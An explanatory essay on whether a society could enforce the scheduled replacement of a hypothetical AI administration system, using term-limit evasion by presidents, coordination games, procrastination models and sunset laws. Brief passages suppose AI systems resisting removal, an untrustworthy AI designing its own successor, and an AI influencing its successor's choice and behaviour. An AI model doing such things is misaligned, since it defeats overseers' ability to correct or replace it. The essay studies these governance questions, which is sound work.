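# Enforcing the Scheduled Replacement of an AI System That Society Depends On

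## What replacing an AI system on schedule involves

Scheduled replacement means handing a role to a new holder on a date set in advance, whether or not the present holder has failed. Countries do this with presidents, and some writers on AI governance discuss it for AI systems that hold real authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a hypothetical AI role in government that human institutions could suspend, replace or dissolve, and would have to reauthorise at regular intervals. Such a rule is fairly easy to write, but it is much less clear whether anyone could carry it out after a country had relied on the system for years.

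A hypothetical country of ten million people gave an AI system a role of this sort eight years ago. The Central Administration System (CAS) decides who qualifies for benefits and how much they get, assesses tax returns, and tells power stations when to run. Parliament set a term of eight years, after which CAS must give up the role. The term ends this 31 December. CAS has worked well by most accounts. Benefits arrive on time and blackouts have become rare. Meanwhile, the benefits ministry closed most of its regional offices, the tax authority let its assessors retire without hiring new ones, and the grid operator kept a control room with a small crew that mostly watches. The maker of CAS sells a newer model, and a rival firm would like the contract. The ministry still has the rule-based benefits calculator that CAS replaced, but nobody has updated it since.

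CAS is the incumbent, and whatever takes the role next is its successor.

### The five steps

For CAS to be replaced on schedule, someone with authority has to give the order, a successor has to exist, someone has to judge it fit, live work has to move to it (the cutover), and nobody may quietly bring CAS back afterwards. These are separate jobs, mostly done by different people, and any one can fail even if the others succeed.

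Replacing CAS on schedule requires someone to give the order. Rost's condition is that the power to dissolve an AI's role must rest with identifiable human institutions, and that using it must not require abilities those institutions lack. A fixed date helps meet the second requirement because anyone can tell when it has arrived. Removing CAS for poor performance would mean proving the performance poor, and Rost argues that overseers lose the capacity to do this when a system far outstrips them. But if the law allows extending the incumbent's term whenever its departure would harm the public, someone has to estimate that harm, and CAS may well produce the best estimates in the country. Replacement could also fail because three agencies use CAS and each may assume that another is supposed to give the order.

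An order also has to take effect both in law and on the machines. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a contractual "kill switch" for AI agents, distinguishes removing an agent's access from revoking its authority. Revocation settles the legal position of whatever the agent does afterwards. Under the proposed scheme, it also cancels every credential derived from the revoked one, including those of sub-agents (helper programs that the main agent has set to work). CAS would need both steps, because an official could lawfully reconnect it the next morning if engineers only cut its access, and it would go on granting benefits without the legal power to do so if parliament only ended its authority. The same paper repeats legal scholar Noam Kolt's warning that ending an agent can be costly or impractical where large economic losses would follow, and a contract clause would not prevent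 those losses.

A successor may not exist on the replacement date. A spare system costs money every year and shows no benefit in most years, so it is easy to cut from a budget. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives an example from banking, in which a firm replaces the rules engine that monitored its transactions with a machine-learning model, then scraps the engine. Even if the new model is excellent, the firm has nothing to go back to. *Manage*, a chapter of the AI risk playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends plans for backup systems and advises organisations to consider workable alternatives that don't use AI. The old calculator in the imagined country is not a workable alternative, because the benefit rules have been changing for eight years.

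Judging fitness is hard because someone has to choose what counts as a good answer. If the test is agreement with past CAS decisions, a rival loses marks for being right where CAS was wrong. If the successor must match CAS on everything from its first day, probably no candidate passes, and CAS stays by default. A test can also be too lenient. Shelby describes "silent degradation", in which a model keeps returning answers on time and in the expected format while the answers get worse. A trial that mostly measured whether the successor stayed online would miss this. A trial of a few months may also not include a winter emergency on the grid, the situation people would most want to test.

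At the cutover, the difficulty shifts to everything connected to the incumbent. NIST's *Govern*, a companion chapter of the playbook, says that a policy for retiring an AI system typically addresses users' concerns, business continuity, systems upstream and downstream, data-retention rules, possible future investigations, and migration to the replacement. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) sets a stricter standard, defining a system as replaceable if the operator can swap one model for another, or fall back to a reduced mode, without losing policy continuity, audit continuity or human authority. Audit continuity means that if a claimant appealed in November against a cut in benefits, someone can still see in January why CAS made the cut. Policy continuity is lost if the thresholds that parliament chose exist only in the maker's prompts and filters, which leave with the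 maker. The paper proposes keeping such rules in a layer that the state controls.

There may also be more to switch over than people expect. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that stopping a component is not the same as stopping the process it belongs to. Copies of CAS might run in several data centres, and a hospital's scheduling software might use its grid forecasts without anyone at the ministry knowing.

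The successor makes its early mistakes just after the cutover, when CAS may still be in storage. NIST notes that organisations may store decommissioned models for a set time, and there are good reasons to, such as lawsuits and investigations. A stored copy also lets the country switch back for a day if the new system collapses. But because staff already know how to use CAS, restarting it would also be the quickest way to answer complaints about the successor. Officials might restart CAS "temporarily" for the grid, or let the new system consult it on hard decisions until CAS was making most of them again. NIST advises setting criteria for redeployment, and for CAS these would have to specify who may restart it and for how long.

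### Four kinds of replacement

How hard this is depends on what replaces CAS. The options, roughly from easiest to hardest, are a newer model from the same model family (the line of models made by one developer), a rival's system, simpler software, and human decision-makers. A newer model fits the existing contract and connections, and staff already know how to work with it. A rival's system needs new connections, a transfer of data and new approval. Simpler software has rules that people can read, but it will do some of the work worse. On the grid, for example, the operator might have to keep more power stations running in reserve. Returning to human decision-makers means recruiting and training thousands of people, which could take years.

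The order will not hold everywhere. For example, benefit rules are already written in law, so a plain calculator may be easier to introduce for benefits than a rival's AI.

A newer model of the same family is also the replacement most likely to meet a term limit formally while defeating its purpose. Two reasons to limit the term of a system like CAS are that it may have an unnoticed fault, which does more damage the longer the system stays, and that one supplier may gain power over the state that the state can no longer reduce. A newer model from the same developer may well inherit the fault if the developer built it from similar data by similar methods, and it leaves the supplier's power intact. The incumbent system may even have helped to make it. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) discusses an extreme case from the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, in which a system called Agent-4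 has the task of designing and aligning its successor, Agent-5. If Agent-4 is untrustworthy, replacing it with Agent-5 achieves nothing.

Suppliers change the model underneath a service, sometimes without notice, so the maker of CAS has probably replaced the underlying model many times over eight years. If the eight-year limit is written to apply to a model version, the maker complies through ordinary updates and never has to withdraw CAS. To be effective, the limit would have to cover the model family or the supplier.

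An in-family replacement is still useful because it can fix known faults and makes staff rehearse a cutover, which they would otherwise never do. But it shouldn't count as evidence that the country could manage without the supplier.

### Staying without resisting

CAS could be fully "corrigible", the term AI safety researchers use for a system that cooperates with correction and shutdown, and still be running in ten years because the people around it have their own reasons to keep it. Claimants want their money on the usual day, a minister does not want a blackout in an election year, and companies that have built their billing around CAS don't want to rebuild it. Much writing on AI control focuses instead on systems that resist their own removal.

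Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to step in because it has no workable alternative. They do not treat this as inevitable. Independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested transition procedures all make the system easier to stop.

By contrast, *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site about the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, argues that AI would make government easier to change, since a leader who had replaced civil servants with AI could alter what the state does at the press of a button. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks human bureaucracies are easy to change. But the argument is about giving new instructions to a system that stays in place. A president who can redirect CAS in an afternoon may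 still need years to get rid of it, and will have less reason to try.

"CAS cannot be replaced" might mean that nobody is able to replace it, or that people are able to but keep putting it off. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparable line for AI disasters between "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. Almost everything described so far about CAS makes replacement costly but possible. On 31 December, though, the two situations can look identical. If no other software is ready and the crew cannot run the grid by hand, replacement that night is impossible, even if two years of preparation would have made it routine.

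### What dependence means

For replacement, dependence means what people would lose, and for how long, if the system stopped. This definition draws on Shelby, who rates an AI component by how critical it is to a service and what could replace it. A component is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable time and effort, "degradable" if the service could fall back to a manual process or a rules engine, and "irreducible" if there is no fallback and the service would fail too. British financial regulators already require firms to set an "impact tolerance", the maximum acceptable disruption to a service, and Shelby would extend it to cover wrong answers as well as outages.

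CAS gives different results for three services. If tax assessment stops in January, returns pile up and the treasury borrows for a while, but few people suffer before spring. If benefits stop, families miss rent within weeks. If grid control stops, the crew may have only minutes to take over before districts lose power. Shelby adds that a supplier behind several services can matter more than it appears to from any one of them, because if the supplier fails, they all fail together.

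A system's popularity is different from society's dependence on it. A country might be fond of a chatbot that it could lose overnight without much harm, or loathe an automated tax assessor that it needs to collect revenue. An opinion poll would show whether voters will complain when the system goes, which affects whether politicians act, but it would reveal very little about what stops working.

Dependence can also grow while the AI stays the same. In another of Shelby's examples, a firm uses an AI assistant for customer queries and keeps a staffed contact centre that could take over. If managers shrink the contact centre to save money, the firm becomes more dependent on the assistant. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" when it exists in the documents but the manual process behind it has disappeared or deteriorated. The closed benefits offices are a fallback of this kind.

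### Handoff and handback

Handoff is the usual word for letting AI make the important decisions. Kokotajlo distinguishes two kinds. In trust-handoff, people rely on an AI not to harm them when it could. In decision-handoff, the AI makes the decisions in practice, even if a human still signs them. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king has the legal authority, but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. A minister who signs whatever benefit schedule CAS drafts is in the king's position. One reader objected that trust-handoff is a vague concept, since a company's employees could also wreck the company by acting together, and nobody says that the shareholders have handed over trust. Kokotajlo treats both kinds as matters of degree, which partly answers the objection but leaves it hard to say when a handoff has happened.

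Opinions differ on whether handoff is a mistake at all; Forethought, a research organisation, published an essay arguing that the right kind of it is the future to aim for. Either way, it may not be permanent. A forum post, *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, discusses handback, the return of decisions to people, and suggests four reasons why AIs might choose it:

- They conclude that the handoff was a mistake by human standards, for example because it lacked broad consent.
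- They have achieved the limited goals they took on.
- They could go further only by becoming more capable or entering unfamiliar conditions, and cannot make themselves trustworthy there.
- They are misaligned (their goals differ from what people intended), know it, and are honest enough to give the decisions back.

The post concludes that handback is likely enough that people should keep their own decision-making institutions in the meantime. In all four cases the AI starts the handback, whereas under a term limit people start it on a date known years ahead. The argument for keeping the institutions therefore applies at least as strongly to CAS.

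A reader's reply to *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* accepts that conclusion but finds it too weak. The reader argues that institutions can formally survive while losing the competence to take back control. Reviewing an AI's proposals gives people practice in judging someone else's solution, but not in producing options, deciding under pressure and seeing the decision through. People also tend to delegate the demanding decisions first, which are the ones that built their judgment. The loss is hard to see because reviews can still sound competent, and it is even harder to see when the AI performs well, because nothing goes wrong to expose it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) gives a similar warning about whole societies that forget how to sustain what they still depend on.

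The reply offers an argument but no measurements, so it can't show how fast competence fades. But it fits Shelby's rule that a human fallback counts only if it has staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to stay able. By that rule, the grid's control room is a doubtful fallback. It has a crew and a legal mandate, but the crew has spent most of eight years watching rather than doing the work.

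## How term limits on human rulers are enforced and evaded

Presidents provide the best record of scheduled replacement, because many constitutions limit them to one or two fixed terms. The record since 2000 mostly doesn't support the common belief that the courts make presidents leave, with the army behind them if necessary.

In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) studied 234 incumbents in 106 countries whose presidential terms ran out under a constitutional limit between 2000 and mid-2018, counting a president twice if he reached two end dates. For each one, they used news reports and scholarship to work out whether the incumbent tried to stay, by what means, and what went wrong if he failed. Talk alone did not count as an attempt, so they left out Brazil's Lula, who turned down a third term that his supporters proposed. They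 included Zambia's Frederick Chiluba because he pushed for a constitutional change and dropped it only the day before the bill was due in parliament.

They found sixty attempts to stay in office, which they describe as about a third of the incumbents who reached the end of a term, although sixty out of 234 is closer to a quarter. Outside the world's strongest democracies, about half of incumbents tried to stay. Around a third of all attempts failed. Counting both these failures and the presidents who never tried, the limit held in roughly five cases out of six, mostly because the president left without trying to stay.

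None of the sixty attempts involved ignoring the constitution outright. China's government routinely violates the constitution's free speech clause without changing it, but when Xi Jinping wanted to serve more than ten years, it amended the constitution first. Versteeg and colleagues explain this by how easy a term limit is to check. Anyone can tell when a second term is over, while people can argue for years about whether a government respects free speech.

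Presidents therefore look for a legal way around the date. Versteeg and colleagues sort the attempts by main strategy:

| Strategy | What the incumbent does | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Changes the constitution to remove or loosen the limit | 40 | 60% |
| Courts | Gets judges to interpret the limit away | 6 | 83% |
| Controllable successor | Hands the office to an ally and governs through him | 6 | 33% |
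| New constitution | Argues that terms under the old one don't count | 5 | 100% |
| Delayed election | Postpones the vote, usually citing instability | 3 | 100% |

Amendment accounts for about 66% of the attempts, and the rates for the other strategies are each based on a handful of cases. The rates also partly reflect which presidents choose each strategy. All sixteen attempts to abolish the limit by amendment succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen attempts to add a single term failed. Asking for less probably didn't make success less likely. The study suggests that the strongest presidents try to abolish the limit and weaker ones ask for one more term.

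Getting past a term limit doesn't always keep a ruler in office. Senegal's Abdoulaye Wade persuaded the constitutional court that a new constitution had reset his term count, then lost the 2012 election, partly because voters resented the manoeuvre.

Installing a controllable successor has been the least successful way to evade term limits. Vladimir Putin managed it with Dmitry Medvedev, but four of the six presidents who tried it failed. The successor gains the powers of the office and can use them to defy the former president. An AI system that helps to build its successor might do better, because it could influence both the choice of successor and how that successor behaves.

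### Who stopped the presidents who failed

In 2010, Colombia's Constitutional Court struck down a planned referendum on a third term for President Álvaro Uribe, and he stepped down even though some reports put his approval rating at ninety percent. Niger's court tried to block a similar effort by President Mamadou Tandja in 2009, but he disbanded the court and appointed new judges.

More often, courts helped the incumbent. They played some part in thirty percent of the successful attempts. In Nicaragua, Honduras and Bolivia, judges removed the limits themselves, partly on the ground that a limit violates the right to take part in politics. Bolivia's court did this after voters had rejected the change in a referendum. A president who controls the courts needs to persuade only a few judges, and he may use pressure as well as legal argument. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020)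 describes a case in Burundi, where the constitutional court approved a third term in 2015. The court's vice president refused to sign, fled to Rwanda, and said that several colleagues had changed their votes after death threats, though others dispute this account.

In Niger, Burkina Faso and Honduras, armies removed presidents whom protesters, foreign donors or other branches of government already opposed. In Niger, unions and civil society groups had joined the protests, and the United States and the European Union had frozen aid. In Burkina Faso, tens of thousands of people had protested, and some had burned the parliament building. In Honduras, congress and the courts had blocked the president's referendum, but the supreme court still abolished the term limit within six years of his removal.

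Fifteen of the forty amendment attempts failed, most of them because of popular resistance. In twelve of the fifteen, the president met resistance he had not expected. In Zambia and Nigeria, the president's own party turned against him.

Resistance seems to work best when it is broad. Malawi's President Bakili Muluzi bribed politicians and used his party's youth militia to intimidate opponents, and in July 2002 his bill to abolish the presidential term limit fell three votes short. By then students, religious leaders, civil society groups and foreign donors had begun to oppose him together, and eight members of his own party had campaigned against the bill. A later bill to allow one extra term died in committee. Some of the country's leading businessmen had also joined the opposition, hoping for a better chance at government contracts under a new president.

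Protest alone isn't always enough to preserve a term limit, though. Cameroonians rioted in 2008, partly over Paul Biya's plan to abolish the limit. Dozens died when he used force, and the amendment passed. Versteeg and colleagues also had to judge the cause of each failure from press reports and other secondary sources, so "twelve of fifteen" is an approximate count.

*Legalistic autocrats* (2025) uses new data on countries that became democracies in recent decades to study how compliance with term limits depends on whether the two chambers of parliament vote on constitutional amendments together or separately. If they vote together, a president with a large majority in one chamber may be able to outvote a hostile majority in the other.

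In the United States, Donald Trump has repeatedly threatened to seek a third term, and his company sells "Trump 2028" hats. A third term would plainly violate the Twenty-Second Amendment, as Just Security's *No Indispensable Man* argues. Under the criteria of the 2020 study, these threats and merchandise don't yet count as an attempt to evade the term limit.

### Enforcement as a coordination problem

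A protester or a rebel legislator who acts alone takes a risk and probably achieves nothing. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the policing of rulers as a coordination problem, in which each person's best move depends on what they expect others to do. A ruler respects the limits out of self-interest if enough people would resist a breach together.

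An example shows the difficulty. Suppose a president stays past the end of the term, and the unions and the churches can each resist or stay at home. Getting the president out is worth 5 to each group. Resisting lowers a group's payoff by 2 and works only if both groups resist. Each cell below lists the unions' payoff first.

| | Churches resist | Churches stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Unions resist** | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
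| **Unions stay at home** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the unions expect the churches to resist, they get 3 by joining and 0 by staying at home, so they join. If they expect the churches to stay at home, they get −2 by resisting and 0 by staying at home, so they stay at home. The churches reason in the same way. It is therefore stable for both groups to resist or for both to stay at home, and if both stay at home, the president survives although both want him gone. If the unions are unsure, they should resist when the probability *p* that the churches will join is above 0.4, because their expected payoff from resisting, 5*p* − 2, is then greater than zero.

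A clear date helps by raising *p*. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the churches would join if they agreed that the president had broken the rules. If the rule is vague, such as a duty to leave once the president no longer serves the public, the unions might think there is only a 50% chance that the churches agree. The probability that the churches join is then 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35, and the unions stay at home. With a fixed date nobody can miss the breach, so the probability is 0.7 and the unions march, even though their grievances and the risks of marching are the same.

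*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) models a population deciding whether to protest against its ruler. The ruler divides the country's revenue among the citizens and keeps the rest. If at least *k* citizens protest, the ruler falls, but each protester loses something whether or not the protest works. In one stable outcome, the ruler keeps everything and nobody protests, because one protester changes nothing. If citizens can see only their own share, and small protests go unnoticed, this is the only kind of stable outcome. Someone who receives nothing can't tell whether the neighbours also received nothing, or whether they are angry enough to act.

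Regular elections solve this, because everybody notices when a scheduled election doesn't take place. The results also pool what people know privately about how the ruler has performed. In the published version, Fearon (2011), the electoral calendar and known rules likewise serve as a public signal that lets people coordinate a rebellion if a ruler suspends elections or blatantly rigs them.

A fixed end date for a president's term doesn't guarantee resistance when it passes. People may all stay at home because each expects the others to. An incumbent can also get the date changed legally, which leaves no obvious breach to rally against. This helps explain why presidents work so hard to make their extensions legal, and why a friendly court is so useful to them. Amending the constitution is riskier than getting a court ruling because it usually takes a public campaign and sometimes a referendum,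 which gives opponents something else to organise around.

### Letting the incumbent come back

Enforcement is easier if the incumbent has less reason to resist. Dixon and Landau argue that a lifetime ban creates an "end game" problem. A president who obeys it loses power for good and may also lose protection from prosecution. The only gain is a better reputation, which matters little to someone who can never run again. They would ban only consecutive terms, so that a president must leave but may return after at least one term out of office.

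A chosen successor can turn against the president who picked him, as happened in Ecuador. In 2015 President Rafael Correa wanted to abolish term limits. Facing street protests, he accepted a version that took effect only after the 2017 election, so he could not run that year. He probably expected to come back. But his chosen successor, Lenín Moreno, built up his own support, turned against him and held a referendum that restored the limits. Something similar happened in Colombia, where Juan Manuel Santos won the presidency with the backing of his predecessor, Álvaro Uribe, and then pursued a peace deal that Uribe detested.

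Ex-presidents often try to return. In eleven Latin American countries with such rules, they ran in half of the elections open to them. Putin is the obvious counterexample. He left the presidency in 2008, kept much of his power as prime minister, and took the presidency back in 2012. Dixon and Landau acknowledge that their examples are not a proper test. Only about 15% of the presidential systems they counted clearly use such a ban. The Ecuadorian case also worked because Correa seems to have misjudged his chances, and other presidents may learn from his mistake.

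For an AI system, the right to return would matter mainly to its maker. CAS, the imaginary country's administration system, would be badly out of date after eight years out of use. But if its maker could bid again after one term out, the maker would have less reason to fight the end date in court and more reason to hand over its data in good order. Someone else would have to run benefits, tax and the grid during that term, so the country would have a working alternative to compare with the maker's new bid.

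### What changes with an AI incumbent

CAS lacks nearly everything that makes presidents hard to remove. It has no constitutional office, troops or party, and it won't get them unless people provide them. It can't appoint judges or dissolve parliament, it doesn't face prison after its term, and ending that term doesn't require mass protests.

But extending CAS's term could also be easier than extending a president's. Countries put presidential term limits in their constitutions so that a simple majority can't remove them, and many of the presidents who failed to extend their terms couldn't get an amendment passed. A limit on CAS would probably be in an ordinary law, which a government with a majority could change in a week without bribing or threatening anyone.

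Judges would not owe their jobs to CAS, so they might be more willing to rule against an extension than judges whom a president controls. But court staff may search case law and summarise filings with a model from the maker of CAS, in which case a ruling that drives the maker out of government could disrupt the court's own work. Lawyers for benefit claimants could also argue that replacing CAS puts their clients' right to be paid at risk, just as lawyers in Honduras argued that a term limit violated political rights. A court can declare that CAS's authority has ended but can't supply another system, so a judge who believed that benefits would stop would probably leave CAS in place by suspending the ruling to give the ministry time.

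Occupying a data centre with soldiers would be of little use. Niger's army removed a president and ran the country until an election filled the office. If soldiers shut down CAS, they would still need another way to run benefits and the grid. The army also needs electricity, and may use the same maker's software to plan its supplies.

Civil servants matter more than soldiers when replacing CAS. A president who overstays needs officials to keep obeying him, so he is weakened if they refuse to cooperate. But if officials refuse to cooperate with a cutover, CAS stays in place. They may have good reasons to refuse, since they would have to learn a new system and take the blame for its early mistakes.

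The request for an extension may well come from these users. Presidents also like to be asked to stay. In 2015, 3.6 million Rwandans signed petitions for a constitutional amendment that would let Paul Kagame run again, and after it passed he agreed to run, with a show of reluctance. It is hard to know how freely people sign such petitions in a country like Rwanda. A petition from the benefits ministry to keep CAS could be entirely sincere, which would make it harder to turn down.

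A rival supplier has a clearer interest in enforcing the date because it wants the contract, as Malawi's businessmen wanted theirs. It can pay lawyers and brief members of parliament who no longer know enough to question the ministry. But a rival can help enforce the date only if it can stay in business for eight years without the contract. It would also want CAS replaced by its own product, even where simpler software would do.

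The biggest difference is likely to be the lack of protesters. Organisers might use an assistant from the maker of CAS to plan a march, but they could switch to another one fairly easily. Their main difficulty would be finding people who wanted to march, because most people would notice little gain from replacing a system that pays them on time. Suppose the unions and the churches value its removal at 1 instead of 5, while resisting still lowers a group's payoff by 2. Each group now loses 1 by resisting, even when it is certain that the other will join. A clear date can't help, because the groups no longer have a coordination problem and would rather keep CAS than resist.

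People could come to hate CAS, for example if it wrongly stopped thousands of payments. Its removal might then be worth 5 again, and the crowds might come. But the government would probably be removing it for that failure, whether or not its term was up.

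## Why officials extend a term when the end date arrives

If nobody protests, whether CAS ends on schedule depends on the minister and the officials who have to act on the end date. They may have sincerely supported the term limit when parliament passed it and still want an extension when the date comes. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is best when people make it but no longer looks best when they have to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

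### Promises that look worse when they fall due

The standard account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which gives patents as one example. A government promises patents to encourage invention. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so a government that decided again each year would cancel the patent. Inventors would expect this and invent less. Kydland and Prescott conclude that policymakers who pick the best action each year, taking the past as given, can do worse by their own standards than those who follow a fixed rule.

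The policymakers in this theory share the public's goals and consider the whole future. But they don't take into account that people based their earlier decisions partly on what they expected the policymakers to do now.

If CAS is still running on 1 January, the officials may have been unable or unwilling to replace it. They may also have learned something that justified changing their minds, for example that the successor had failed its winter trial.

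Officials unwilling to replace the system will usually say they have good reasons for changing their minds, so it helps to have a test of those reasons. Kydland and Prescott note that a plan can specify different actions for different events. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* likewise counts a plan as a rule if it sets out in advance how to respond to different circumstances. One can therefore ask whether the parliament that set the term would have written in an exception for this event if someone had described it at the time. It probably would have made one for a war, but it would not have made one for the expense and disruption of replacing CAS, because everybody knew about those when they voted.

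### A model of deferral

Suppose replacing CAS costs *S*, including rebuilding connections and retraining staff, and the government pays it all at once. From the next year on, the country gains *b* a year from lower prices and less risk from unnoticed faults. *S* grows at a rate *g* for each year of delay, as more services come to rely on CAS. Officials discount next year's money at a rate *r*.

If they wait a year, they lose *b* and pay (1 + *g*)*S* instead of *S*. They also give later costs less weight, by a factor β (beta), because someone else will probably be in office to bear them. They therefore defer if

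β × (*b* + (1 + *g*)*S*) / (1 + *r*) < *S*

Let *S* be 10 billion, *b* 1 billion, *g* 10% and *r* 5%. A patient planner, who gives later costs their full weight (β = 1), replaces CAS on time, because replacing it now costs 10 billion and waiting a year costs (1 + 11)/1.05, or 11.4 billion. To an official with a β of 0.7, waiting seems to cost only 8.0 billion, so the official defers. A year later *S* is 11 billion, waiting again seems to cost less, at 8.7 billion, and the official defers again. With these numbers, the official defers whenever *S* is above 2.5 billion, and so keeps deferring as *S* grows.

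This official thinks CAS is worth replacing. A gain of 1 billion a year forever is worth 20 billion at a 5% discount rate, or 14 billion to someone who gives the future a weight of 0.7, which is still more than the 10 billion cost of replacement. Replacing CAS today would be worth 4 billion to the official, but replacing it next year looks better, at 6 billion. The official can therefore sign a one-year extension and sincerely intend it to be the last.

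The last two columns of the table give the net gain, in billions, from replacing CAS in each year rather than keeping it forever.

| Years after the end date | *S* | Net gain to patient planner | Net gain to official (β = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 14.6 | 5.4 | −0.6 |
| 7 | 19.5 | 0.5 | −5.5 |
| 8 | 21.4 | −1.4 | −7.4 |

During the first three years, an official forced to choose between replacing CAS and keeping it for ever would replace it. From year four, the official would keep it. By year eight, postponement has raised *S* above 21 billion, more than the 20 billion that replacement is worth, so even the patient planner would keep CAS, although replacement would still be possible. Honest reviewers would recommend an extension that year, and they would be right about the costs.

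The model assumes that each year the official believes the job will get done the next year. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) studied this kind of β in individuals in *Doing It Now or Later*, and they give an everyday example. In February, almost anyone would choose seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April over eight hours on 15 April. When 1 April comes, most people put it off. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive if they don't expect to behave like this, and sophisticated if they do. In their model, even a slight bias towards the present can seriously harm a naive person when the effort of a task comes before its benefits, because the person keeps planning to do it tomorrow. Sophisticated people do the task sooner because they know that waiting leads to more delay.

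A sophisticated official would reason backwards. Whoever is in charge in year four will refuse to replace CAS, so the official in year three has the last chance to do it and will take it for a gain of 0.7 billion. Earlier officials expect this and leave the job to year three, although at the end date itself the choice between replacing CAS and waiting is almost a tie. CAS is therefore replaced three years late, at a cost of 13.3 billion, which is bad but much better than never replacing it.

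Knowing that governments procrastinate may not be enough to make officials act in time. *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination* (Cerrone and Lades, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants had to do a task on one of three dates. Those who were aware of their own bias did it significantly later than those who weren't, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The participants were individuals doing a small task, so the result doesn't apply directly to ministries.

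Policymakers can have a β below 1 even if they don't lack willpower. Harstad (2020), in *Technology and Time Inconsistency*, shows that they have time-inconsistent preferences if they fear losing power. In Harstad and Kessler's *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, policymakers want future policies to be environmentally sustainable but are tempted to raise consumption while they hold office. Both works are theoretical, and the 0.7 used here is an illustration, not a measurement. Career civil servants may expect to stay longer than their minister and so care more about later consequences, but they would also take more of the blame for a bad cutover.

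The model also simplifies by treating *b* as known and constant, when it may be the hardest number to estimate. If *b* were 0.5 billion instead of 1 billion, the whole gain would be worth 10 billion, and nobody would have a reason to pay 10 billion for it. The model also leaves out any penalty for missing the date. To make the official replace CAS on time, an extension would have to bring the official an immediate penalty equivalent to 2 billion, perhaps in lost votes or a public scandal. By year eight, the penalty would have to be about 5 billion.

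The assumption that *S* grows matters most. If tools for moving data and retraining staff improved quickly, *S* might fall, and waiting could be sensible. With the other numbers unchanged, even the patient planner waits if *S* starts to fall by more than 5% a year. If it falls by 10% a year, the planner replaces CAS in year four, for 6.6 billion, while the official with a β of 0.7 waits until year eighteen. A falling *S* therefore eventually ends the postponement, but it also makes a short delay harder to criticise, because an official who is procrastinating and one who is sensibly waiting for a lower cost will both ask for another year.

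### When users expect an extension

So far we have assumed that *S* grows by itself. In practice it also depends on what the users of CAS do before the end date, which depends on whether they expect officials to enforce it.

Suppose a hundred agencies and companies use CAS. Each can spend 30 million to prepare for a successor by keeping its own records in order and training some staff. If the replacement goes ahead, preparation saves a user 80 million in disruption costs. If parliament extends the term, the preparation is wasted. A user will therefore prepare if it thinks the chance of replacement is above 30/80, or 37.5%.

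If all hundred users prepare, *S* is only 2 billion, below the official's threshold of 2.5 billion, so the official replaces CAS on time and the users were right to prepare. If none prepare, *S* is 10 billion, the official defers, and the users were right not to prepare. Both outcomes are stable under the same official, law and date, because a user benefits from preparing only if nearly all the others prepare too. The good outcome is cheaper, at 5 billion including preparation, but fragile. Seven unprepared users are enough to push *S* past 2.5 billion, so a careful user who suspects that seven others are careless has little reason to spend 30 million on preparing.

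Kydland and Prescott describe the same loop with houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built there. But people know that if enough of them build, the government will protect them with dams and levees, so they build, and the government protects them. They would have stayed away if they had believed the government would refuse, but that refusal stops being credible once families live there.

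Their version works even with perfectly patient officials. If unprepared users raised *S* above 20 billion, a patient planner would also keep CAS, and users who foresaw this could safely ignore the end date. At 10 billion, the planner would still replace CAS, so users would prepare. Impatience makes the loop much easier to start, because users need to raise *S* only to 2.5 billion.

Each extension also makes the next one more likely. Users see that preparing for the original date wasted money and that ignoring it did no harm, so fewer prepare for the new date. The rival supplier, having wasted money on its own bid, may not pay for another serious one, so officials may have no rival offer to consider when the new date comes.

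### Laws and agencies with expiry dates

Legislatures have long used sunset clauses, which end a law or an agency on a set date unless lawmakers vote to continue it. Without such a clause, a law or an agency normally continues if lawmakers do nothing.

Texas has reviewed its state agencies in this way since 1977. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews, after which the legislature abolished 42 agencies and programs outright (about 7% of the number of reviews) and abolished another 54 but transferred or consolidated their work (about 9%). Most of the rest continued, usually with changes. In 2007, for example, the legislature continued 14 agencies, abolished one, and abolished another but moved its functions elsewhere, according to the commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007). The legislature also extended the Office of State-Federal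 Relations for two years so that the review could continue.

The transfers are the closest match to replacing CAS because the work continues under someone else. In 2025 the legislature ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass a bill to continue it. Legislators passed a separate bill that moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department. The lottery never stopped, and it faces another limited review in 2028–29. Texas could do this because it already had a department able to take on the work.

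Texan reviews ask whether the state still needs an agency, and often it does, so a survival rate of more than 80% does not show that legislators procrastinate. A term limit on CAS would require replacement even if CAS had done well, so continuing it would break the rule, whereas continuing a useful agency does not. The Texan figures show that an expiry date mostly leads to reform of the incumbent. The commission says that 80% of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which wants smaller government, complains that sunset bills are "must pass" and that special interests use them to expand the state. A supplier could similarly add new duties for CAS to a bill that extends its term.

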